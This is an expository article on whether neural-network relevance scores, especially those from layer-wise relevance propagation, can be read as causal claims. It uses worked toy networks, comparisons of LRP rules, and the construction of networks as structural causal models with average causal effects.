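# Causal interpretations of relevance scores in neural networks: layer-wise relevance propagation and structural causal models

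## What would make a relevance score a causal claim?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It passes the output value backward through the layers, dividing it by local rules until each input feature has a share, called its relevance score. A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that describes how variables determine one another and can be used to work out what would happen if someone set a variable to a different value. People often take a high relevance score to mean that the feature caused the network's output, or even that it caused the event the network predicts. The first claim is about the network and the second is about the world outside it, and neither follows from the definition of a relevance score alone.

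### Networks, attributions and baselines

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. The input x = (x₁, …, x_d) is a list of numbers, called features, such as pixel brightnesses or entries in a medical record. Each unit (or neuron) in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before, and the last layer produces the prediction, f(x). Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input.

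For a given input, feature attribution assigns a number to each feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as distributing the credit for a prediction. Most of the methods they survey are designed to produce numbers that sum to f(x) − f(x′), where f is the model, x is the input and x′ is a baseline input used for comparison. The baseline may be all zeros, the average input or, for an image, a blurred copy of it.

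A network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single ReLU unit is enough to show the difficulty:

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.8 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 0.8 when both inputs are 1 and zero otherwise. Against the baseline (0, 0), an attribution for the input (1, 1) has to divide 0.8 between two features that achieve nothing separately. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages the change that a feature makes on joining the others over every order in which the features could join. With two features there are two orders, so

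φ₁ = ½ [f(x₁, x′₂) − f(x′₁, x′₂)] + ½ [f(x₁, x₂) − f(x′₁, x₂)].

The first bracket is 0 and the second is 0.8, which gives φ₁ = 0.4, and by symmetry φ₂ = 0.4. On these inputs the network is a scaled copy of the product x₁x₂, an example that Sarpong and Commey use. They also move the baseline to (1, 0), and all the credit then goes to x₂, although the network, the input and the prediction are unchanged. Both answers are correct, because each divides up the change in output from a different baseline.

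### Structural causal models

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) builds an SCM from two sets of variables and a set of functions. The model explains the variables in V, each of which takes its value from an equation vᵢ = fᵢ(v, u). The variables in U are background factors, for which the model contains no mechanism. Their values determine the values of all the variables in V. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee et al., 2021) includes a probability distribution over U in the definition, so the model also specifies how often each combination of background values occurs.

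Ice-cream sales and drownings rise and fall together. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu et al., 2024) uses them as the standard example of association without causation. A small SCM of a beach, with heat as the common cause, needs three binary variables: whether the day is hot (H), whether the kiosk sells ice cream (I) and whether there is a drowning accident (D).

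- H = U_H
- I = H · U_I
- D = H · U_D

U_H stands for the weather, U_I for whether the kiosk has staff and U_D for whether the beach lacks a lifeguard. Suppose these are independent, half of days are hot, the kiosk has staff on 80% of days and the lifeguard is missing on 25% of days. Accidents then happen on 25% of days with ice-cream sales and about 4% of days without.

An intervention, written do(I = 0), replaces the equation for I with the constant 0 and recomputes everything downstream. In the beach example, this means closing the kiosk. Since I appears in no other equation, the accident rate does not change. The gap between 25% and 4% arises entirely because most days without ice-cream sales are cool.

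A counterfactual concerns one particular situation u. Pearl defines the value Y would have had if X had been x as the solution for Y in the modified model, with the background factors held at u. Finding it takes three steps. Suppose a hot day (H = 1) had ice-cream sales (I = 1) and an accident (D = 1). The first step, abduction, is to infer the background factors from what happened, and here U_H, U_I and U_D must all be 1. The second, action, is to replace an equation, in this case the one for I with I = 0. The third, prediction, is to solve the modified model. D is still 1, so the accident would have happened even without the ice-cream sales. If H is set to 0 instead, D becomes 0.

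A unit-level effect is the change in the outcome for one situation. The average causal effect (ACE) is the expected value of that change over many situations. In the lifeguard example, heat has an effect of 1 on accidents on days without a lifeguard and 0 on days with one. A quarter of days have no lifeguard, so the average effect is 0.25, although the effect on any single day is either 0 or 1.

### Three readings of the number 0.4

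Now suppose the small network predicts the risk of an accident from beach records. Its first input is ice-cream sales and its second is the absence of a lifeguard. Temperature is not an input. On a day when both inputs are 1, the predicted risk is 0.8 and the Shapley score of ice-cream sales is 0.4.

"Ice-cream sales contributed 0.4" is true, given the zero baseline and the Shapley rule. It reports how an accounting scheme divides 0.8.

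Setting ice-cream sales (x₁) to 0 and leaving x₂ alone lowers the output from 0.8 to 0, so it is false that changing ice-cream sales would change the output by 0.4. Setting x₂ to 0 instead has the same effect. The two unit-level effects therefore add up to 1.6, twice the output, and scores that sum to the output cannot both match them. In a network without interactions, such as f = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂, the score of 0.4 is also the effect of removing the feature, which makes a score easy to mistake for an effect.

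"Ice-cream sales caused the accident" is also false, because closing the kiosk would not prevent any accidents. Inspecting the network could not reveal this.

Average causal effects (ACEs) are further candidates. If the lifeguard is missing one day in four, the network's expected output is 0.2 under do(x₁ = 1) and 0 under do(x₁ = 0), so the average causal effect is 0.2. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) defines the ACE of an input neuron as E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] minus a baseline. The default baseline is the average of that expectation over all the values the neuron could be set to, weighted equally. For the two values here, that baseline is 0.1, so the effect is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

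| Quantity for ice-cream sales | System | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley score on this day, zero baseline | network | 0.4 |
| Drop in predicted risk on this day if x₁ is set to 0 | network | 0.8 |
| Average effect of x₁ = 1 compared with x₁ = 0 | network | 0.2 |
| Average effect compared with a random setting of x₁ | network | 0.1 |
| Effect of closing the kiosk on accidents | beach | 0 |

Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, sorts explanations by whether they are associative or causal and by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon it models. In one of his examples, a patient's predicted stroke risk is high but would have been low with a body-mass index of 27 instead of 33. That statement can be correct about the predictor without establishing whether losing weight would protect the patient. Freiesleben and his co-authors argue that advice aimed only at changing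 the prediction leads people to game the predictor.

The word "caused" is also hard to define, even for someone who knows the whole causal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic idea that if event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred. It reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this kind for single events. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause is a more elaborate attempt.

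### The network SCM and the feature SCM

There are therefore two causal models. In the network SCM, the variables are the network's inputs, neurons and output, and the equations are its layers. The feature SCM describes how the features of the object, the day or the patient cause one another in the world.

Anyone who has a network's weights knows its SCM completely, and can measure a unit-level effect by running an input, changing a value, and running the same input again. By contrast, Pearl points out that no experiment can establish which recovered patients would have stayed ill without treatment, because nobody can test the same patient both with and without it.

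Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that, without controlled supervision, we largely cannot verify claims about what a language model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention nobody ran. Their caution matters most when the variable is a human concept such as refusal, because it is uncertain which pattern of activity, if any, represents the concept. When the variable is a single input or neuron in a deterministic network and its new value is specified, running the intervention shows what the network would have done.

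The obstacle to measuring causal effects directly is the number of runs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that this takes one forward pass per component, and that a complete account of n components takes 2ⁿ passes because their effects need not add up. For twenty components, that is more than a million passes. Relevance propagation needs only a single forward and backward pass, so a proof that its scores equal some causal effect would be useful.

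Some researchers distinguish attribution scores from causal effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studies Shapley-type scores for the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activity in one layer of a language model. The paper classes the scores as correlational and measures causal effects separately, by setting a feature to zero or shifting its value and recording how the language model's behaviour changes. The comparison run sends the activity through the same autoencoder without an edit, so that reconstruction error is not mistaken for an effect. However, the scores explain a probe attached to the model, while the interventions measure effects on the model itself. The scores and the measured effects could therefore disagree even if the scores described the probe perfectly, so a causal claim may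 need to specify whether it concerns the probe or the language model.

Researchers have to construct the feature SCM themselves. Xia and colleagues prove that, outside a set of cases of measure zero, two models can agree on all observational data and disagree about interventions, and that this limit holds for neural networks however expressive they are. In the beach example, if the records contain only sales and accidents, a model in which eating ice cream raises the risk of drowning fits them exactly as well as the model with heat, but the two models disagree about whether closing the kiosk would save lives. Choosing between them requires assumptions or experiments beyond the records.

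Cheng and colleagues derive conditions under which an effect inside a predictor also holds in the world. The predictor must match the conditional probabilities in the data exactly, the independences in the data must match those in the causal graph, no variable of the system may be missing, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. Under these conditions, the average effect of a feature on the prediction is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The beach network does not meet them, because heat is missing and ice-cream sales stand in for it. Cheng and colleagues accept such a proxy for the hidden cause when the aim is to explain a model, but it cannot replace heat when someone must decide about the kiosk.

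Separating the two models shows that a disagreement in the literature is mostly verbal. Cheng and colleagues call the effect of changing a feature in a model inherently associational, and Sarpong and Commey classify most attribution methods the same way. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and describe the same operation as an intervention. They distinguish an object's true feature from the value entered into the algorithm. The two are ordinarily equal, but one can overwrite the entered value without changing the object, and predicting the result doesn't require knowing how the true features affect each other.

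This distinction changes the scores. Janzing and colleagues consider f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input, on data where the two features are always equal and each value, 0 or 1, has probability one half. Computing a Shapley value against the average prediction requires a rule for filling in absent features. Drawing an absent feature from its distribution given the features that are present yields φ₂ = x₁/2 − 1/4, so the ignored feature scores 1/4 whenever both features are 1. Drawing it from its overall distribution, which corresponds to an intervention on the inputs, yields φ₂ = 0. Janzing and colleagues conclude that only the interventional version describes the algorithm. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) deliberately does not separate features from inputs and builds the causal relations among real-world features into the explanation. That is a reasonable choice for a reader who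 wants to know about the world, but the accuracy of the scores then depends on the assumed feature SCM.

### Causal semantics

A relevance score has a causal meaning when someone can name a causal quantity, name the model in which it is defined, and show that the score equals or bounds it. Joshi and colleagues argue similarly that interpretability researchers should state the estimand of a claim, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question, and the class of interventions it refers to. They cite probes that read a concept from a layer with high accuracy, although pushing the layer's activity in the same direction does not reliably change behaviour. The probes' accuracy was therefore evidence for a different quantity from the effect of that intervention.

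By this standard, the Shapley score of 0.4 has a causal semantics. Each bracket in the formula is the effect of an intervention in the network SCM, so the score is the average effect of raising x₁ from 0 to 1, once with x₂ at 0 and once with x₂ at 1. If raising x₁ never lowers the output, neither effect is negative, so the effect at the actual input is at most twice the score. In the beach network, it is exactly twice the score, 0.8.

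Researchers must specify more when a relevance score is meant as a causal claim about the world. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) assumes a causal graph over the features and uses the average prediction as its baseline. It aims to capture both the direct and the indirect influence of each feature on the model's output. *CAS* (2026) targets differences in real outcomes. Its score has meaning only under a declared set of interventions and the usual conditions for estimating effects from data, including that comparable cases exist under each setting being compared.

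Relevance scores satisfy conservation if the scores in each layer, including those assigned to biases, sum to the output being explained. This property does not make the scores causal claims. For an output of 0.8, the splits 0.4 + 0.4, 0.8 + 0 and 1.8 − 1 all satisfy conservation, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. The Shapley value's formula includes interventions, but LRP uses sharing rules instead, so whether its scores equal any causal effect depends on what those rules compute.

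## How does layer-wise relevance propagation compute its scores?

LRP starts with an ordinary forward pass, which computes every unit's activation for the given input. It then sets the output unit's relevance score to that unit's value. For a classifier, this is usually the score of the predicted class before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. LRP then works backward through the network, dividing each unit's relevance score among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit feeds several others, LRP adds up the shares it receives from them.

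Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the general sharing formula as

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ zⱼₖ / (Σᵢ zᵢₖ + bₖ) ] · Rₖ.

Here j is a unit in one layer, k is a unit in the next, bₖ is the bias of k, and zⱼₖ measures how much j contributed to k. The inner sum runs over all the units i that feed k. In the simplest version, called LRP-0 or rule 0, the contribution is the activation of j times the weight from j to k, zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ. The other rules change how contributions count.

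### A worked example

A network with two features, two hidden units and no biases is small enough to work through by hand:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

For the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the output is 2.

Under rule 0, h₁ contributes 3 to the output and h₂ contributes −1. These sum to 2, which equals the relevance score to divide, so h₁ receives 3 and h₂ receives −1. The features x₁ and x₂ contribute 2 and 1 to h₁, so h₁ passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. They contribute 2 and −1 to h₂, which sum to 1, so h₂ passes −1 × 2 = −2 to x₁ and −1 × (−1) = 1 to x₂. The total scores are 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

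The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions. Only h₁ contributes positively to the output, so h₁ receives the full relevance of 2 and h₂ receives none. The rule then divides h₁'s relevance between the features in the ratio 2:1, which gives x₁ a score of 4/3 and x₂ a score of 2/3.

Both pairs of scores sum to the output, but they rank the features in opposite orders. While both hidden units are on, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Raising x₁ raises h₁ and h₂ equally, so the two changes cancel in y. Rule 0 keeps the negative contribution of h₂, so it reproduces this cancellation. The z⁺ rule drops that contribution, so x₁ still receives relevance through h₁.

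### The rules and their uses

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 with rule 0, the ε rule and the αβ rules. The z⁺ rule is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The γ rule followed in 2019. In the table below, a superscript plus keeps only positive values and a superscript minus keeps only negative ones. The sums include the bias as an extra unit with an activation of 1.

| Rule | Share of Rₖ that goes to unit j | Typical use |
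|---|---|---|
| 0 | zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ | simple functions, such as the very top layers |
| ε | zⱼₖ / (ε + Σᵢ zᵢₖ) | fully connected layers, topmost convolutional layers |
| γ | aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) | convolutional layers |
| αβ, with α − β = 1 | α zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺ − β zⱼₖ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁻ | convolutional layers |
| z⁺ | zⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ⁺ | convolutional layers |

Rule 0 follows the function and its gradient closely. The gradient of a deep network is noisy, so the scores are noisy too. The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs relevance where the contributions to a unit are weak or contradict one another. The γ and αβ rules suit convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Samek and colleagues explain that it is hard to tell in such layers whether a single pixel contributed positively or negatively, and that favouring positive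 contributions assigns relevance to groups of pixels instead.

In practice, people use different rules for different layers. To explain why a network recognised a rooster, Samek and colleagues use the ε rule in its fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in its convolutional ones. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs and passes all its relevance to that input. The first layer has special rules, one of which uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. Transformers need further rules for attention.

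The choice matters even in the two-unit example:

| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ | Sum over features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ε = 1 | 2 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 7/6 |
| γ = 1 | 12/5 | −2/5 | 16/15 | 14/15 | 2 |
| z⁺ | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1, usual implementation | 4 | −2 | 4/3 | 14/3 | 6 |
| α = 2, β = 1, normalised | 4 | −2 | −4/3 | 10/3 | 2 |

The γ rule is the same as rule 0 at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. The features swap ranks at a γ of about 0.78, so which one ranks higher depends on a parameter that the user sets.

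### Conservation and biases

Conservation requires each unit to pass on exactly as much relevance as it received. The ε rule is designed to violate this. With ε = 1, an unrealistically large value, the features in the example receive 7/6 and the constant absorbs the other 5/6.

The αβ rule can break conservation by accident. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) point out that the rule conserves relevance only if every unit receives both positive and negative contributions, an assumption that the literature leaves implicit. In the example, h₁ receives no negative contributions. The β term is then undefined and implementations drop it, so h₁ has a relevance score of 4 but passes on 8. As a result, the feature scores sum to 6, although the output is 2. Gibaru and Nyiri propose dividing such a unit's score among the contributions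 it has, which restores the sum and changes the sign of the score for x₁.

Errors of this kind multiply with depth. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, on sequences of 100 steps where only step 80 determined the label. The network classified them perfectly, but with α = 1.5, β = 0 and no normalisation, the relevance scores exploded towards the start of the sequence, where relevance passes through the most layers. After normalisation, step 80 had the highest score.

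Rule 0 also assigns relevance to biases. In the beach network, f = 0.8 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), when the input is (1, 1), each feature contributes 1 to the hidden unit and the bias contributes −1. Rule 0 therefore gives each feature 0.8 and the bias −0.8. The total is 0.8, so relevance is conserved, but the features alone add up to 1.6. Xiong and colleagues instead pass no relevance to biases, which would give each feature 0.4. The z⁺ rule also gives each feature 0.4, because it ignores the negative bias.

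In a large network, most of the relevance can end at biases. Gibaru and Nyiri applied several rules to VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and measured how much relevance ended there. It averaged 92% of the output under rule 0, compared with 16% under z⁺. Under rule 0, a heatmap that leaves out the biases therefore accounts for very little of the output, even though the rule conserves relevance almost exactly.

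### Deep Taylor decomposition

Many rules conserve relevance, so choosing one requires a further criterion. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015; journal version 2017) described the earlier choice of rules as mainly heuristic. It also considered requiring every relevance score to be non-negative, but giving the whole output to the first pixel would meet that requirement and still conserve relevance.

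Their proposal starts from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a point by a linear one. Let x̃ be a root point, an input at which f(x̃) = 0. To first order,

f(x) ≈ Σₚ [∂f/∂xₚ at x̃] · (xₚ − x̃ₚ),

and each term of the sum is the relevance score of one feature. The root point serves as a baseline. A good one removes the object that the network detected and changes little else, such as a photograph of a building with only the building blurred. In the two-unit network the nearest root to (2, 1) is (2, 0), where both hidden units equal 2. The gradient there is (0, 2), so the relevance scores are (0, 2), as under rule 0.

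For a deep network, searching for the nearest root takes a lot of computation and may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the single expansion with one for each unit. It models the relevance score of unit k as Rₖ = cₖaₖ, where cₖ is a constant and aₖ is the unit's activation. An expansion at a root point ã in the layer below gives unit j the share (aⱼ − ãⱼ)wⱼₖcₖ.

Different root points produce different rules. Rule 0 corresponds to a root at the origin. For h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), this gives shares of 2 and −1 for every unit of relevance. The z⁺ rule corresponds to lowering only the inputs with positive weights until the unit reaches zero. This happens at (1, 1), where only x₁ has changed, so x₁ receives all the relevance. The ε rule places the root between the origin and the input. Apart from z⁺, the rules in the αβ family have no derivation from a root point. Samek and colleagues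 regard the connection between root points and rules as a strength of LRP because it lets them design a rule for each type of layer.

The approximation's weak point is that it treats cₖ as constant, although cₖ changes with the input because a unit's relevance score depends on everything above it. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums dilute this dependence enough for the approximation to work. In the example, cₖ is constant under rule 0, because the relevance scores are h₁ and −h₂. Under z⁺, the score of h₁ is the whole output, so c₁ = y/h₁, which is 2/3 at the input (2, 1) and 1 at (2, 2). While both hidden units are on, the relevance score of h₁ equals 2x₂ and does not depend on x₁, so an exact expansion would give x₁ a score of zero. The score of 4/3 that x₁ receives at (2, 1) comes entirely from holding c₁ fixed. Two hidden units dilute the dependence very little, so this is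 a hard case for the approximation.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) raise more general objections in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A ReLU network is linear within regions of its input space, and the linear formula is guaranteed to hold only if the root lies in the same region as the input. Deep networks can have an enormous number of tiny regions, and the usual rules don't ensure that the root lies in the input's region. When they tested a small network, the root was outside the input's region for a substantial number of inputs.

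They also prove that the theory does not determine a unique explanation. If the root points stay constant as the input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If the roots may depend on the input, a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation. They contrast this with the Shapley value, which is the only method that satisfies its four axioms. Taylor's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that z⁺ heatmaps are correct, though the heatmaps may still be useful.

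In 2020, Sixt and others found that for some LRP rules, the heatmap stayed the same after they randomised the weights of the last layer. Under the z⁺ rule, for example, a unit's shares are never negative and sum to 1. Multiplying many layers of such shares makes the columns of the product nearly identical, so relevance ends up in much the same place wherever it started. Arras and colleagues claimed in 2022 that deep Taylor explanations do not have this problem. Sixt and Landgraf tried to reproduce that work and concluded that it is difficult to evaluate the quality of an explanation empirically.

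### Relevance as a flow

Gibaru and Nyiri offer a different justification, treating relevance as a flow along the network's connections from the output to the inputs and biases. The relevance entering a hidden unit must equal the relevance leaving it, as with electric current at a junction. The forward pass supplies a reference ρ, with one number for each connection, and the flow should match it as closely as possible.

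Gibaru and Nyiri measure mismatch by relative entropy, which for two probability distributions p and q is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. At each unit, Gibaru and Nyiri compare the proportions in which the flow divides with the proportions in the reference. They then add up these mismatches, giving more weight to units that carry more flow. They prove that exactly one conserving flow minimises the total, and that it follows the LRP sharing formula, sending the share ρᵤᵥ / Σᵣ ρᵣᵥ of unit v's relevance to unit u. Using the contributions z as the reference gives rule 0, and using their positive parts gives z⁺. The αβ rules come from a weighted mixture of the positive and negative parts. If the reference has negative entries, the comparison uses absolute sizes and a separate condition fixes the signs.

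In the example, the reference for the connections from h₁ and h₂ to the output is (3, −1) under rule 0 and (3, 0) under z⁺. Each flow matches its own reference, so both mismatches are zero. The minimum is zero for every admissible reference, so minimising the mismatch gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem does not determine which reference to use or guarantee that the resulting scores are faithful to the network.

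A new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, comes from comparing the flow with the reference on each connection instead of comparing proportions at each unit. Its scores depend on the scale of the hidden units. Multiplying a unit's activation by nine and dividing its outgoing weights by nine leaves the function unchanged, but in a small example it raises the relevance through that unit from 10/3 to 30/7. The z⁺ rule gives 4 in both cases.

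The theory does not determine which rule to use, so they compared the rules on VGG-16 for faithfulness, localisation and class similarity. To measure faithfulness, they blurred patches of 200 photographs, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and took the area between the two curves of the network's output. Localisation is the share of relevance that falls on the animal in 200 pet photographs. Class similarity is the rank correlation between the absolute values of the heatmaps for the network's top two classes, measured on 50 photographs.

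| Rule | Bias share | Faithfulness | Localisation | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z⁺ | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| α = 2, β = 1, normalised | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| αβ weighted by unit activity | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Random scores | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

On the faithfulness test, Rule 0 does only slightly better than random scores. Its positive and negative scores alternate from pixel to pixel and largely cancel within a patch. The other rules do much better, although Gibaru and Nyiri note that the test favors heatmaps that cover the object. Those rules also rank the pixels almost identically for the network's top two classes, which is much what one would expect from Sixt et al. (2020). Such a heatmap may show where the animal is, but it does little to explain why the network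 chose one class over the other.

They also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. The output hardly changed, but 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLU units switched on or off, and a different input became the maximum in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The rule-0 heatmap changed by 1.5% in the median case, while the heatmaps from z⁺ and two αβ variants changed by 0.06% to 0.11%.

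The two-unit network shows how a gate can do this. With x₁ = 2, h₂ switches off as x₂ rises past 2, while the output passes through 4 without a jump. Rule 0 gives relevance scores close to (0, 4) just before the switch and close to (2, 2) just after it. The z⁺ scores are close to (2, 2) on both sides. The rule 0 scores jump because large contributions of opposite sign cancel inside h₂, and these are no longer counted once the unit switches off.

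The rankings do not hold for every architecture. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden units can have negative values, z⁺ lost a median of 45% of the output because some sums had no positive contributions to receive relevance. Rule 0 reached a faithfulness of 0.216, and the αβ rule weighted by unit activity scored highest, at 0.249.

### Relevance as a measure over paths

Xiong and colleagues describe relevance in terms of walks, each of which picks one unit from every layer, from the input to the output. They assign each walk a relevance, which can be negative, and require the relevances of all walks to sum to 1. A unit's relevance is the sum of the relevances of all walks that pass through it. Relevance is therefore a normalised signed measure, which is like a probability distribution except that some values may be negative.

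The relevance of a walk is the product of the shares along it. Summing these products one walk at a time would be impractical in a large network, but the sums can be computed layer by layer, with each unit passing a running total to the layer below. Xiong and colleagues prove that this procedure, known as message passing, is LRP.

Under z⁺, the measure for the example is an ordinary probability distribution, and one can picture a walker who starts at the output and moves backward. The first step leads to h₁ with probability 1. From there, the walker goes to x₁ with probability 2/3 and to x₂ with probability 1/3. Multiplying these by the output of 2 gives the z⁺ scores, 4/3 and 2/3. Under rule 0, the first step has weights of 3/2 for h₁ and −1/2 for h₂, and the four walks have these relevances:

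| Walk | Product of shares | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| y → h₁ → x₁ | 3/2 · 2/3 | 1 |
| y → h₁ → x₂ | 3/2 · 1/3 | 1/2 |
| y → h₂ → x₁ | −1/2 · 2 | −1 |
| y → h₂ → x₂ | −1/2 · −1 | 1/2 |

The two walks that end at x₁ cancel, and those that end at x₂ add up to 1, or 2 after multiplying by the output.

Relevance can be conditioned in the same way as probability. The relevance of unit A given unit B is the relevance of the walks through both, divided by the relevance of the walks through B. This gives, for example, the share of a hidden unit's relevance that goes to a particular pixel.

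Conditioning is different from intervening on B. It selects some of the walks from a completed forward pass and rescales them, leaving every activation and share unchanged. Setting B to another value changes the contributions that depend on it and may switch gates, which produces a new output and new shares. For example, under z⁺, no walk through h₂ carries relevance, but setting h₂ to 0 would raise the output from 2 to 3.

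Gibaru and Nyiri make a similar distinction when they condition on where the relevance flow ends. In the median case across 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the head covered 21% of the image and received 42% of the output under the z⁺ rule. Half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels in a late layer of VGG-16. They caution that these shares describe the flow under the chosen rule and do not test the units' causal role.

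Xiong and colleagues ran such a test by removing units. For sets of units in two layers, they took the original output, subtracted the outputs after removing each set alone, and added the output after removing both. This isolates the part of the output that depends on the two sets together. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the relevance of the walks through both sets had a correlation of 0.95 with this quantity. The correlation fell to 0.45 for sets in three layers, and was 0.53 for channels in VGG-16. Adding up the sets' ordinary LRP scores gave lower correlations of 0.46, 0.01 and almost zero, respectively.

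## How does a neural network become a structural causal model?

A neural network becomes a structural causal model (SCM) when its neurons are treated as variables and its layers as equations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built an attribution method on this model in 2019. They credit Kocaoglu and others, who had modelled networks as causal graphs in 2017, and add the step of assigning each input a causal effect on the output. Later work on direct, indirect and intrinsic effects in networks starts from the 2019 construction.

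### From layers to equations

The background factors U determine the input neurons, so all the randomness enters with the input. The rest of the computation is deterministic, which makes counterfactuals simple because abduction only requires recording the input.

The causal graph alone explains little. Intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link from each one to every neuron downstream, so, as *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes, the resulting graph only reproduces the network's architecture. A useful explanation must also include the sizes of the effects.

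Chattopadhyay and colleagues want the effect of inputs on outputs, so they remove the hidden layers by substituting each hidden neuron's equation into the layer above. The two-unit network from the previous section becomes

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

This reduced model gives the same results as the full one for interventions on x₁ or x₂. It cannot represent do(h₂ = 0), because h₂ is no longer a variable.

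Recurrent networks must also be unrolled in time. Their hidden state feeds back into itself, which puts a loop in the graph, and an SCM with loops may not determine a unique distribution over its variables. Unrolling gives each neuron a separate copy at every time step, so arrows only run forward in time. After the hidden states are removed, each input has arrows to the outputs at its own time step and later ones.

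### Causal attribution

The causal attribution of an input xᵢ is its average causal effect (ACE), the expected output under do(xᵢ = α) minus a baseline. This expectation is the average output when xᵢ is set to α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. By default, the baseline is the average of this expectation over all values of xᵢ, weighted equally, but a user can choose another distribution or a fixed reference value. *Contrastive ACE* (2021) applies this definition to domain generalization, the task of making a classifier work on kinds of data absent from its training.

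In the two-unit network, let x₁ be 0 or 2 and x₂ be 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. There are four possible outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The averages on the right are the expected outputs under do(x₁ = 0) and do(x₁ = 2), and those at the bottom are the expected outputs under do(x₂ = 0) and do(x₂ = 1). Raising x₁ from 0 to 2 adds 0.5 to the expected output, and raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1.5. If the interventions use only the values in the table, the baseline is 0.75 for both inputs, and the causal attributions are 0.25 for x₁ = 2 and 0.75 for x₂ = 1.

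These numbers depend on which interventions the analyst considers. If x₁ can take any value between 0 and 2 with equal probability, its baseline rises to 0.875 and its attribution falls to 0.125.

The attributions also don't satisfy conservation. They sum to 1, but the output at (2, 1) exceeds the average output by 1.25. The other 0.25 comes from the interaction between the inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider conservation irrelevant here because they measure each input's strength separately rather than trying to divide up the output.

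### Estimating the average

Computing the expectation directly takes one forward pass per training example for every value of every input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead approximate the network f by a second-order Taylor expansion around μ, the vector of average inputs with α in place of the average of xᵢ. The first-order terms vanish, because deviations from the average cancel, which leaves

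E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) · Σ).

Here ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the inputs under the intervention. The trace, Tr, weights the network's curvature by how much the inputs vary together. The procedure is:

1. Compute the means and covariances of the inputs from the training data.
2. Replace the mean of xᵢ with α, and set its variance and covariances to zero because it no longer varies.
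3. Evaluate the formula, and repeat for evenly spaced values of α.
4. Fit a polynomial to the results, using Bayesian model selection to choose its degree. This polynomial, the causal regressor, gives the expectation for any other value of α.
5. Average the polynomial over the range of xᵢ to obtain the baseline, and subtract it.

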